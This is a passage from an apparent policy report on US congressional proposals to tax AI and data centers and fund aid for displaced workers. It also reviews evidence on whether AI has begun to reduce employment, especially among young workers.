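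Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. The Tax Foundation is a think tank that favors letting businesses deduct investments in full at once. The estimate ranges from $17.5 billion to about $46.5 billion, depending mainly on how many data centers the bill covers. Allowing for a slightly smaller economy lowers the central figure to $18.2 billion.

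About 87% of the $29.9 billion comes in during the first four years, and the annual effect turns negative in 2034. The government collects more tax at first because companies have to wait for their deductions, and less later when they take them. Wyden's version would probably raise more because it covers more data centers, but the revenue would follow the same pattern. The money could help cover startup costs, but a permanent benefit needs funding every year.

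The excise tax would have to provide that steadier revenue. At 3%, it would raise $3 billion a year for every $100 billion of taxable receipts. The jobseeker allowance could cost as much as $74 billion a year, and raising even a quarter of that would take more than $600 billion in taxable receipts.

The two drafts do not appear to be legally tied, so Congress could pass the benefits without the tax, or pass the tax and spend the money on something else. The Senate Finance Committee headline says the excise tax would "Fund Worker Assistance," but the announcement does not describe a trust fund or other mechanism linking the tax to the unemployment bill, and that bill has no section on data centers. In August the staff were still asking the public how to spend the revenue, though they wrote that Wyden's priority was direct aid to people harmed by AI.

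Other Democrats would tax electricity instead. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity. Leddy reports that Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which could go to public lands, housing, infrastructure and hazardous waste cleanup. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supports Wyden's tax and suggests adding a tax on energy use.

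### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Sen. Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24, 2026. *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that new taxes on AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies would pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits. Unlike Wyden's announcement, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026) describes a dedicated federal trust fund. A trust fund reserves money for particular purposes, although a later Congress can change those purposes.

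The AI Horizon Fund would cover more kinds of help than Wyden's unemployment bill. Besides job training and paid work that carries a credential, its supporters mention apprenticeships, AI literacy courses and help for people starting businesses. In a statement released by Sen. Mark Kelly's office, Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, singled out a large expansion of national service jobs. He said these jobs could give people experience if AI takes over the entry-level work where they would normally get it. He also said unemployment benefits would be large enough to support a family while a worker looks for a new job.

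The bill puts a price on "computational processing" and defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of binary data, which Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, calls an odd choice. The amount of data is a poor indicator of how much computing a task takes or whose job it affects. Ten kilobytes is about three pages of plain text, enough for an AI system to settle a simple insurance claim. One minute of video might take up 60 megabytes, or 6,000 units. If the tax applied equally to both, a company that used AI to sharpen a one-minute video would pay 6,000 times as much as one that used it to replace an hour of a claims clerk's work.

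The advertising tax has a different weakness, which is that an AI company would pay nothing on its subscription sales, even if its product displaced thousands of people. Some of the biggest sellers of online ads also develop AI, and the tax would raise revenue from their ad sales even if AI earned them little.

### Casar's token tax and public jobs

Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House, 2026) on August 6, 2026, with fellow Democrats Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Ro Khanna of California, also a Democrat, joined two weeks later.

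The bill would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models, with exceptions for some research and nonprofit uses. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, a company would owe either 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of its revenue from AI services plus certain dealings with related companies, whichever is higher.

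The revenue calculation gives the higher tax unless the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. They could be worth that much if a company gives AI away or hides its price in a larger software package. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said that using two measures stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

The 2% and 3% tax rates apply from the start and rise when unemployment exceeds 5%. The bill measures unemployment using U-4, which adds to the official count people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point above the official rate, so the starting tax rates would probably have applied in early 2026. The tax could begin to rise before extended benefits began under the 5.5% trigger in Wyden's 2025 bill.

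All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, modeled on the New Deal's Works Progress Administration. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, elder care, health, housing, infrastructure, conservation and local news. Recipients would have to hire people for at least 30 hours a week and provide health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, PRIA notes. A person, not a machine, would have to do the main duties of each job. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for job training.

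The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) gives no revenue estimate. If the tax covered $100 billion of AI sales, the 3% rate would bring in $3 billion a year. If each public job cost $70,000 with benefits, that would pay for about 43,000 jobs, or 34,000 if the full fifth went to training. Both totals are small compared with the millions of people who are unemployed, so a program on the scale of the 1930s would need much higher rates or much larger AI sales.

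Other members of Congress want to give people money or training. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, would create a national fund that could pay Americans directly. Casar said relying only on job training would be like "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic." He told the New York Times that "a small universal basic income for everyone" would be "dystopic" because people want to contribute.

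A public job also gives a displaced worker something to put on a résumé and can produce a service that others need. But a laid-off accountant may not want to build houses or care for children, and a local agency may take months to create a suitable job. Unemployment benefits reach more kinds of workers and start sooner.

### The three taxes on one company

A hypothetical company, Larkspur, shows how differently the taxes would work. Each year it sells $20 billion of AI services and rents all its computing from a data center operator for $8 billion. Its models process 10 quadrillion tokens, worth $2 per million. At about four bytes per token, that is 4 trillion of Kelly's 10-kilobyte units.

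In this example, Wyden's assumed rate is 3% and Kelly's assumed price is one-hundredth of a cent per unit. Larkspur's figures are also assumptions. Casar's rates are the starting rates in the bill.

| What happens (illustrative figures) | Wyden: tax on data center receipts | Kelly: tax on processing | Casar: tax on tokens or sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $240 million | $400 million | $600 million |
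| AI prices fall by half and use stays the same | $240 million | $400 million | $300 million |
| Larkspur makes half of its service free | $240 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Use doubles, but better chips keep the rent the same | $240 million | $800 million | $1.2 billion |

The totals in the first row depend on the assumed rates, so the changes between rows matter more. In the last row, Larkspur's AI does twice as much work and may displace more people, but the data center tax does not rise. Casar's tax doubles in that row, but it falls by half in the second row, where competition drives down prices. That could be a serious weakness, because cheaper AI gives employers more reason to use it instead of workers. Kelly's tax follows use in both cases, as long as the AI is used for text rather than video.

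The operator would pay the $240 million due under Wyden's tax, while Larkspur would pay the other two taxes.

### Who would bear the cost

A company that pays a tax can often pass the cost on to its customers. If the operator of Larkspur's data center raised the rent by $240 million, Larkspur's costs would rise by 1.2% of its sales. Larkspur could then raise its prices by about that much, and the businesses that use its AI could raise theirs in turn. Gordon and Patel write in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, published by the nonpartisan Tax Policy Center, that the cost of a token tax can spread across the economy because AI goes into so many other products.

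The share of the tax that operators pass on depends on demand. If data centers are scarce, operators may already charge as much as customers will pay, and the tax would come mostly out of their profits. Over time, lower profits would discourage new construction until rents rose. Wyden's staff expect hyperscalers to bear most of the tax, which is plausible for the first few years but less certain later.

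A tax on receipts can take a large share of an operator's profit if the operator can't pass the tax on to its customers. Suppose Larkspur's operator makes a profit of $800 million on its $8 billion in receipts. The $240 million tax would take 30% of that profit. If the profit were only $160 million, the tax would turn it into a loss. Lautz and colleagues give a similar example, in which a 4% tax on receipts takes 40% or 200% of net income, depending on a company's costs.

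Casar's office says the token tax would also save jobs by helping to offset the tax break companies get when they automate. At the starting rates, that effect would be tiny. If an employer replaced a clerk earning $60,000 a year with an AI service costing $6,000 a year, a 3% tax would add at most $180 to the price, while the employer would save $4,590 in payroll taxes on the clerk's wages. A 10% token tax, which DuckDuckGo founder Gabriel Weinberg has said the search company would pay, according to Osmonbekov, would add only $600.

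This fits the basic conflict Gordon and Patel see in any AI tax. A tax high enough to slow AI shrinks the sales that the tax depends on and gives up some of the economic gains, while a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. At 2% or 3%, Casar's tax is clearly the second kind, so it should be judged on the jobs it can fund.

### Avoiding the taxes or moving abroad

Wyden's tax may be the easiest to avoid by moving computing abroad. It covers data centers in the United States, and the white paper says only that foreign ones "merit further consideration," although any services sold to U.S. customers from data centers in space would be taxable. Larkspur could rent computing in Canada and serve the same American customers. Lautz and colleagues warn that the tax could push investment abroad and weaken the U.S. lead in AI.

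Wyden's staff reply that the plan will not end data center construction or threaten that lead. They suggest that obstacles other than tax may keep companies from leaving. Moving a data center means finding power, land and fast connections elsewhere, and a 3% tax would not always justify the move. But companies would have more freedom in choosing where to build a new data center than in moving a finished one, and Wyden mainly wants to tax new ones.

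Taxing AI at the point of sale avoids much of this problem. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* that a token tax can reach AI where people use it rather than where companies host it. Larkspur would owe the same tax on a sale to an Ohio hospital whether the computing took place in Ohio or Canada. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, so the government would not have to invent a new measure.

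A token tax is harder to apply to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, because there may be no sale to tax. Rep. Greg Casar's bill would charge a company that uses such a model, but only if it does so "to reduce workforce costs," according to his office. That again raises the problem of deciding which job losses AI caused. A company could say that the software helps its staff, then let the department shrink as people leave.

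### Whether revenue rises when jobs disappear

A tax to help displaced workers should raise more money when more of them need help. Casar designed the token tax to do this in two ways. AI sales should grow as companies replace workers, and the tax rate rises with unemployment. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, said the tax would raise little revenue if predictions of mass job losses turn out to be wrong. But it could still raise a lot if companies buy a great deal of AI to help their staff rather than replace them.

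Casar's tax rate would also rise with job losses unrelated to AI. In a financial crisis, companies might lay people off and cut their spending on AI. The rate would then go up while AI sales were falling, which could leave revenue flat and would raise costs for businesses in a recession. Unemployment insurance, by contrast, builds up reserves in good years. The bill would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, but an ordinary recession might not qualify.

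The timing is worse for revenue from repealing the tax breaks Wyden targets. Ending bonus depreciation would raise the most money while companies are building data centers, and the worst job losses could come years later. Congress could save the early revenue until then, but it would have to set up a fund.

### The case for taxing profits and capital gains instead

Economists on both the left and the right have objected to singling out AI, arguing that Congress should tax its gains through broader taxes. Gordon and Patel expect most of those gains to go to people who own companies and other assets, whose income the government taxes more lightly than wages. They would consider raising taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, or ending the rule that eliminates tax on an asset's past gains when its owner dies. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning think tank, recommends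 similar changes.

The Tax Foundation agrees that Congress should tax profits, but thinks existing taxes already do so. In its view, those taxes would collect more as AI raised profits, wages and investment values, and special rules for data centers would mainly complicate the tax code. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model bills for states, wants Congress to ban discriminatory federal taxes on AI, according to its *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*.

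Gordon and Patel also worry that an AI tax would distract Congress from the national debt. They cite a working paper by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, which found that AI could reduce projected federal debt by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP over three decades. Debt would still rise from 101% of GDP to about 126% by 2056. The largest reduction came in the scenario where workers lost jobs and the savings went to the wealthy, although the government taxed only a fraction of those gains.

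Asked why a token tax is better than a higher corporate tax, Casar replied that corporate profits "could be related or unrelated to the A.I. itself," according to TaxProf Blog. That distinction matters if the tax is meant to charge AI companies for harm, but much less if the goal is to raise money, since a displaced worker gets the same help whichever company pays. The economists have the better argument on raising money, because a broad tax on profits can raise more at a lower rate and also reaches companies that replace workers with AI, such as an insurer that replaces its clerks.

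But taxes on sales, tokens or data center receipts have the practical advantage of collecting money from AI companies that aren't yet profitable. A company that spends heavily on growth can displace many workers before it makes a profit, while paying little or no corporate income tax. Sanders would address this delay through public ownership instead. The senator's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give the public a stake through shares, Osmonbekov reports. The public would gain if the companies became more valuable, but the fund might have little cash to spend on displaced workers until it sold shares or received dividends.

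The white paper from Wyden's staff says Congress should consider the data center changes in addition to raising the corporate tax rate and the tax on stock buybacks.

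## The case against new federal benefits and taxes now

Some officials and economists think Congress should not change benefits or taxes for now. The Trump administration set out much of the reasoning in two chapters of the president's annual economic report in April 2026. That was six months before Wyden's draft, so the administration was making a general case for growth, work and training rather than responding to his proposal.

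The views of Republicans on the congressional tax committees are harder to establish. Blake's article on the draft quotes none of them. In March 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that the current Congress had shown interest in overseeing the expired pandemic programs, especially in preventing and recovering fraudulent payments.

### Waiting for the layoffs to appear

Blake writes that AI has not yet caused major displacement and that a permanent program is a large commitment to make based on a forecast. In *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, Fruits and Stout (2026) ask whether AI will cause disruption "large enough to justify new regulatory intervention," which puts the burden of proof on people who want to act. Niloy Ray, a lawyer who advises employers on AI, told Bloomberg Government it was not a "fait accompli that AI will suddenly eliminate all these jobs."

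Researchers at groups that want Congress to act accept that the evidence is thin. Beech (2026) concludes in an Equitable Growth brief, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, that federal data cannot yet show whether or how AI is changing the labor market. Federal surveys often record only whether a company uses AI, and nothing connects that answer to what happened to its workers.

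Congress could also misjudge the kind of harm. If AI mostly slows hiring, longer benefits for laid-off workers would miss many of the people it hurts. A 22-year-old who never got a first job has no earnings for a state to replace. This is a better reason to wait than low unemployment, because the answer could change what Congress should build. (Wyden's jobseeker allowance would cover that person.)

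A mistake would also be hard to undo. States have often cut the number of weeks they pay benefits, but under the bill they could not go below 26. Changing that minimum would take another federal law and, in practice, 60 Senate votes. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the new minimums an expiration date, like the one in Trade Adjustment Assistance.

Supporters can reply that clear evidence may come too late. Large language models have spread so recently that any lasting effect "would likely take years to show up" in economic data, according to Brookings. States would then need time to rewrite their laws.

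The argument for waiting is also much weaker for the bill's extended benefits than for its higher regular benefits. Extended benefits cost almost nothing while unemployment is low, so Congress would risk little by passing them early, but higher regular benefits would cost money from 2028 even if AI layoffs never came.

### Expecting AI to create more work

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the current evidence on jobs "mixed" and argues that making workers more efficient can increase demand for them. Economists call this Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient engines had increased the use of coal. This can happen only if AI makes workers much more productive, the savings lower prices, and customers respond by buying a lot more.

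Suppose a firm's ten bookkeepers serve 100 clients, and AI lets each serve 20 instead of ten. If lower prices bring in 20 more clients, the firm needs only six bookkeepers. It needs 200 clients to keep all ten, and with 300 it would hire five more.

The White House chapter suggests this may be happening with radiologists. Their employment is historically high, despite past predictions that AI would replace them. New technology also creates occupations nobody planned for, and most Americans now work in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Roll Call reported in July that some experts expect AI to change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment.

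But one of the chapter's own examples shows how many workers this kind of progress can displace. Agriculture employed 43% of American workers in 1860 and 1.2% in 2015. Farms became far more productive, but people did not eat enough extra food to keep everyone farming. The new jobs came in other industries, over 155 years. By contrast, Senator Sanders's staff warned in 2025 that AI "could reshape the economy in less than a decade," Bloomberg Government reported.

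The chapter also concedes that AI could be an exception if it learns to work as independently as people do. At the time, the chapter judged that the best AI agents could not yet carry out substantive projects alone or fully replace even a remote executive assistant. That judgment rests on 2025 evidence and is out of date, because models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The exception therefore deserves more weight than the White House gave it in April.

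Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, was more dismissive of the danger. After a research firm's report on possible AI job losses shook the stock market in February 2026, Yared responded that AI would either raise production and income or fail to deliver on its promise, according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. His response leaves out the case that worries Wyden, in which AI raises total income but many workers lose their income.

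Even if employment eventually grows, people who lose their jobs need money in the meantime, and the new jobs may open years later in another state. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that earlier general-purpose technologies displaced workers during the transition.

### Getting people back to work quickly

The White House's *Work Means More Than Making a Living* (2026) argues that losing a job does harm that money can't repair. Workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs had death rates 50–100% higher in the following years and lived 1 to 1.5 years less on average. Long spells of unemployment also make people much unhappier, while short ones do little damage to their well-being. The paper concludes that rapid reemployment should be the priority, because long absences from work do harm "in ways that income support alone cannot address."

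The White House cites studies from Sweden and Denmark, where the government provides health care, to show that the harm from job loss does not come only from losing medical coverage. The studies are good evidence that cash benefits alone are not enough, but they don't show that smaller benefits would be better. Such severe harm is also a reason to help people who lose their jobs.

The chapter's main remedy is stricter work requirements for programs such as Medicaid and food assistance. Unemployment insurance already requires people to look for work, and the jobseeker allowance would too. Wyden's bill might make people search more slowly by raising benefits, but evidence about work requirements in welfare programs doesn't settle whether it would.

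### Letting states set their own benefits

States pay for regular benefits with taxes on their own employers, which is a strong reason to let them choose the benefits. Wages, living costs and industries also differ between states, so a state with many seasonal jobs may want different rules from one where most people work all year.

A flat national supplement raises benefits by a much larger percentage in some states than in others. When Wyden asked the Senate to pass a benefits bill by unanimous consent in 2020, John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican, brought up the $600 weekly supplement and then discussed his own state, according to the Congressional Record. At today's maximum benefits, an extra $600 a week would raise the top payment by 255% in Mississippi and 52% in Washington.

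Wyden's minimums partly avoid this problem because they depend on local pay. The lowest permissible cap would be $667 a week in a state where the average weekly wage is $1,000, and $1,067 where it is $1,600. The 26-week minimum would not vary, though, and states would have little choice about complying, because losing the federal tax credit would cost employers in a state with 10 million covered workers about $3.8 billion a year.

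Supporters can answer that states compete for employers. A state that raises its payroll tax may lose companies to its neighbors, so each state may keep benefits lower than it would if every state had to raise them. States with low benefits also pass some of the cost of a recession to the rest of the country when Congress steps in with emergency money. A federal minimum therefore seems justified, though it need not be as high as Wyden's.

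The administration does not favor state control in everything to do with AI. Bloomberg Government reported that it had threatened to cut funds to states that regulate AI in ways that could stifle innovation. State workforce agencies, for their part, want more flexibility in job training but also more investment and improvements to unemployment insurance, according to NASWA's *2026 Legislative Priorities*. (NASWA is the agencies' national association.)

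### What the bill might cost

The Senate Finance Committee announcement gives no cost estimate for the unemployment bill. States now pay about $39 billion a year in regular benefits, which allows a rough calculation for the largest provisions:

| Provision | Assumption | Yearly cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher regular benefits | The average payment rises 40%, from $492 to about $690 a week | $16 billion | Employers, through state taxes |
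| Extended benefits in every state | 1.8 million people draw 13 extra weeks at $690 | $16 billion | Federal government |
| Jobseeker allowance | A quarter of unemployed people outside the state programs draw $250 a week all year | $19 billion | Federal government |

These figures show only the scale of the cost. They leave out paying benefits for more weeks in states that now offer fewer than 26, and covering gig workers who would become employees. Extended benefits would cost nothing in most years but far more than $16 billion in a deep recession. Still, when extended benefits are in effect, the three items together would cost more than states now spend on regular benefits.

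The $16 billion for regular benefits comes to a little over $100 a year for each covered worker. Employers in states with low benefits would pay much more, and employers in Washington would pay less. Where a state taxes only the first $7,000 of pay, raising another $100 per worker would require increasing the tax rate by 1.4 percentage points. An employer there would owe the same $100 for a part-time cashier earning $15,000 as for a manager earning $150,000. The tax would therefore be largest relative to pay in low-paid jobs, unless the state taxed more of each worker's pay.

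Employers may also recover some of the tax by holding down raises. This objection is the most concrete because the cost is fairly certain, while the number of AI layoffs is not. Congress could reduce the cost by phasing in the minimums or helping states pay for them. Wyden's data center tax could help fund that aid, but the Real Estate Roundtable, a trade group, calls his changes to tax breaks "discriminatory tax penalties."

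Supporters can point out that Congress pays for a weak system anyway when a crisis comes, as it did with the $600 weekly supplement in 2020. Congress chose a flat amount partly because many states' computers could not quickly work out a percentage of each person's pay. Someone who had earned $600 a week and qualified for $300 in state benefits got $900, or 150% of their old pay. Wyden's emergency supplement would raise benefits to no more than 100% of a worker's old pay.

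### Repairing the system first

Both sides draw lessons from 2020, when states had to build a program for the self-employed from scratch while new claims overwhelmed their offices and phone lines. In a statement on Capitol Releases supporting Wyden's 2025 bill, Rebecca Dixon, president of the National Employment Law Project, said the pandemic showed "how absolutely critical unemployment insurance is."

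Skeptics see the same experience as a reason to repair the system before expanding it. In July 2024 Wyden and Mike Crapo, the Idaho Republican who now chairs the Finance Committee, introduced a bill to fight fraud, improve state administration and make benefits easier to get. Ten other senators co-sponsored it. State systems were "too often unable to keep up" during the pandemic, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Crapo, Wyden Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Improve Unemployment Insurance* (2024).

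None of the section headings in the U.S. Senate text of Wyden's new draft mentions fraud, computer systems or administration. Yet the draft would have states apply new formulas, reclassify many contractors and start paying people who have no recent employer. The jobseeker allowance would be especially hard to police, because no former employer could confirm a claim. The pandemic program for the self-employed had the same problem.

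A permanent program would at least give states the time they lacked in 2020 to test their identity checks. Congress could also pass the administrative repairs along with the benefits. But a January 2028 deadline looks risky for states whose systems are still weak, and it would be safer to start the program in each state when that state is ready.

The parties also disagree about how to fight fraud. In an April 2025 debate, a senator complained that a Republican bill would lose money overall and cut future fraud prevention to cover its cost (Congressional Record, 2025). The senator also said the bill had no protection for workers who had been overpaid through no fault of their own.

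### What the administration offers instead

The administration wants to prepare workers for AI mainly through training, much of it under existing programs. The Labor Department's head of innovation called AI literacy the "first priority," though "not the entire answer," in Nextgov's *Education and workforce training form core of national AI strategy* (2025). The department also planned to speed up grants and pilot projects under the main federal job-training law.

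Several measures followed in 2026:

- In February the Department of Labor (2026) released an AI Literacy Framework to guide employers, schools and state agencies. It sets no new rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Agency Pushes Employers to Better Train Workers on AI Use* (2026).
- In April the Department of Labor opened a website to help employers add AI skills to apprenticeships or create new ones for AI jobs.
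- The department agreed with the National Science Foundation to connect regional AI training hubs to the public offices that help people find work, the Department of Labor announced. The two agencies will also study how AI is changing jobs, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOL, NSF Partner on AI-Ready Workforce Initiative*.
- The department planned a public collection of government and private data on AI and work, as reported in FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). The hub also offers literacy tools and hiring advice, according to GovCIO Media's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*.

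These measures cost little and don't require a new law. Ray, the employers' lawyer, also prefers incentives and training to penalties, and expects people who are good with AI to spur job growth. Learning to use AI could help a claims clerk whose job is changing, but it would help much less if the employer no longer needs claims clerks, and it would not replace lost wages.

The White House economists would go further and have every training program that takes federal money report how many students finish, how many find work within six months, what they earn and what the course costs. Programs can already report similar information on a federal website, but doing so is voluntary, and 95% of eligible programs leave out median earnings. Because the results of training vary so much, mandatory reporting is probably the administration's most useful proposal for displaced workers. It would also improve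 the training in Wyden's bill.

They also suggest letting workers deduct a wider range of training costs from their taxable income, as companies do with equipment. The deduction would favor people who still earn good salaries. Someone in the 22% tax bracket would save $1,100 on a $5,000 course, while a laid-off worker who owed no income tax that year would save nothing.

Another proposal, SHIELD grants, would support students with good grades from lower- and middle-income families who train for critical industries. Students would have to work in one of those industries for three years within five years of graduating, or repay the grant with interest. The qualifying degrees include computer science, although the White House's own chapter on AI cites research showing falling employment among young coders. If AI takes over much entry-level work, some graduates could have to repay the grant because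 they couldn't find a qualifying job.

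## Whether AI has begun to cost jobs

The case for waiting depends largely on low unemployment, and in November 2026 the rate fell to 4.0%. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026) writes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell for "the wrong reason." The labor force shrank by about 178,000 people in November and by 1 million over the year.

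People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. If all of that 1 million had kept looking and found nothing, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6%. The real effect is probably smaller, because the labor force also shrinks when people retire or fewer immigrants arrive. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), economist Dean Baker said employers had added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over the past three months. With net immigration near zero, that is enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising.

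If Wyden's October draft keeps the triggers in the 2025 bill, extended benefits would be off nationally and stay off for some time. A national unemployment rate of 5.5% would mean about 2.5 million more unemployed people than now. The half-point trigger is closer, because if the three-month average bottomed out at 4.0%, a rise to 4.5% within a year would be enough.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

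Layoff announcements are down this year, but employers blame AI for many more of them. Challenger, Gray & Christmas collected the totals, which Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report*. The AI figures for 2026 come from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, and the AI figures for 2025 come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

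| Period | Announced job cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 9% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

More than half of the drop in total job cuts came from government, where announced cuts fell by 92% after the federal layoffs of 2025. The smaller total makes AI's share look larger, but the number of cuts blamed on AI also rose by 160%.

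Challenger's staff record announced layoffs and the reasons employers give, but they don't check whether software has taken over the work. The cuts may also happen years after they are announced. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030.

A few large companies can also swing the monthly figure. Employers blamed AI for about 1,300 job cuts in October 2026 and, judging by the running totals, only about 140 in December 2025. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had 15,790, so one company may account for much of the jump.

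Andy Challenger said the companies that mention AI now include "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies" (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November for all reasons, the most on record for that industry.

Job cuts attributed to AI have averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026. U.S. employers laid off or discharged roughly 1.7 million people a month in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even if AI caused every cut attributed to it, those cuts would equal less than 1% of that number.

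### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Those firms had between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees.

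They identified the jobs AI might affect using a measure from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. It starts from the Labor Department's list of the tasks in each occupation. A task counts as exposed if a large language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse, and as half exposed if the model would need extra software to do that. For example, if a chatbot alone could halve the time a clerk spends on four of ten tasks, and a chatbot with extra software could do the same for another four, the clerk's exposure is 0.6.

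Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in each with November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups that month, there were about 89 in June 2026, compared with about 110 in the three least exposed groups. Employment of these workers in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed.

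Employment of these young workers therefore fell by 11%. The rest of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs. A boom in such jobs, such as caring for patients, would widen the gap even if AI had no effect.

Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment rose by about 6% in the sample and by about 4% across all ages in the most exposed group. The paper concludes that AI has not caused widespread job losses across the economy.

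Both findings can be true because the affected group is small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall among those workers comes to at most 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years. Some of the people who missed out on those jobs will also have found other work, so losses like these would barely move the national unemployment rate.

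Companies shrank these groups by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The share of young workers leaving their jobs fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations, and at least as much in the exposed ones, which is the opposite of what a wave of AI layoffs would produce.

An exposure score measures what AI could speed up, not what employers do with it, so the authors also looked at how people use Anthropic's Claude models for the tasks in each occupation. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand the task over to the AI, but the authors found no similar decline where people mostly use AI to help them do the task themselves. The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. This is the best reason to suspect AI in particular, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously follow how people use a chatbot.

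### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The Stanford team first published these results in August 2025, and critics "pushed back immediately," according to Fortune (2026). One rival explanation is interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When borrowing costs more, companies put off expansion, and a hiring freeze hurts people without a job more than those who already have one.

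Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. This is how much worse employment growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth:

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
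| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes no difference, but the test is weaker than it looks because its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, while jobs exposed to AI are mostly in offices. Timing is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation, since the gap kept widening through mid-2026, after rates had peaked and fallen.

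Another explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. But leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the gap, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. Hiring did boom across exposed occupations, though. Their employment of young workers rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, and it has since fallen by 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022. The remaining 17 points came afterward, so over-hiring can't easily explain them.

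Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, and adjusting for all three factors leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. Exposed jobs tend to employ college graduates, whose schooling the pandemic disrupted, and employers may have found recent graduates less prepared. But AI is also good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If that is why graduates are struggling, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The study treats 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

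Researchers also disagree about how much remote work, rather than AI, explains weak hiring of junior staff. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), found that the link between AI and weak junior hiring shrinks considerably once they account for remote work. Junior employees who work from home are harder to train, so companies may prefer experienced people. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll records, AI exposure still predicted fewer young hires. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job postings, which could explain the different results.

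Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that their study does not prove that AI caused the decline. They add that no single study, including theirs, should settle the question.

### Studies that find smaller effects or none

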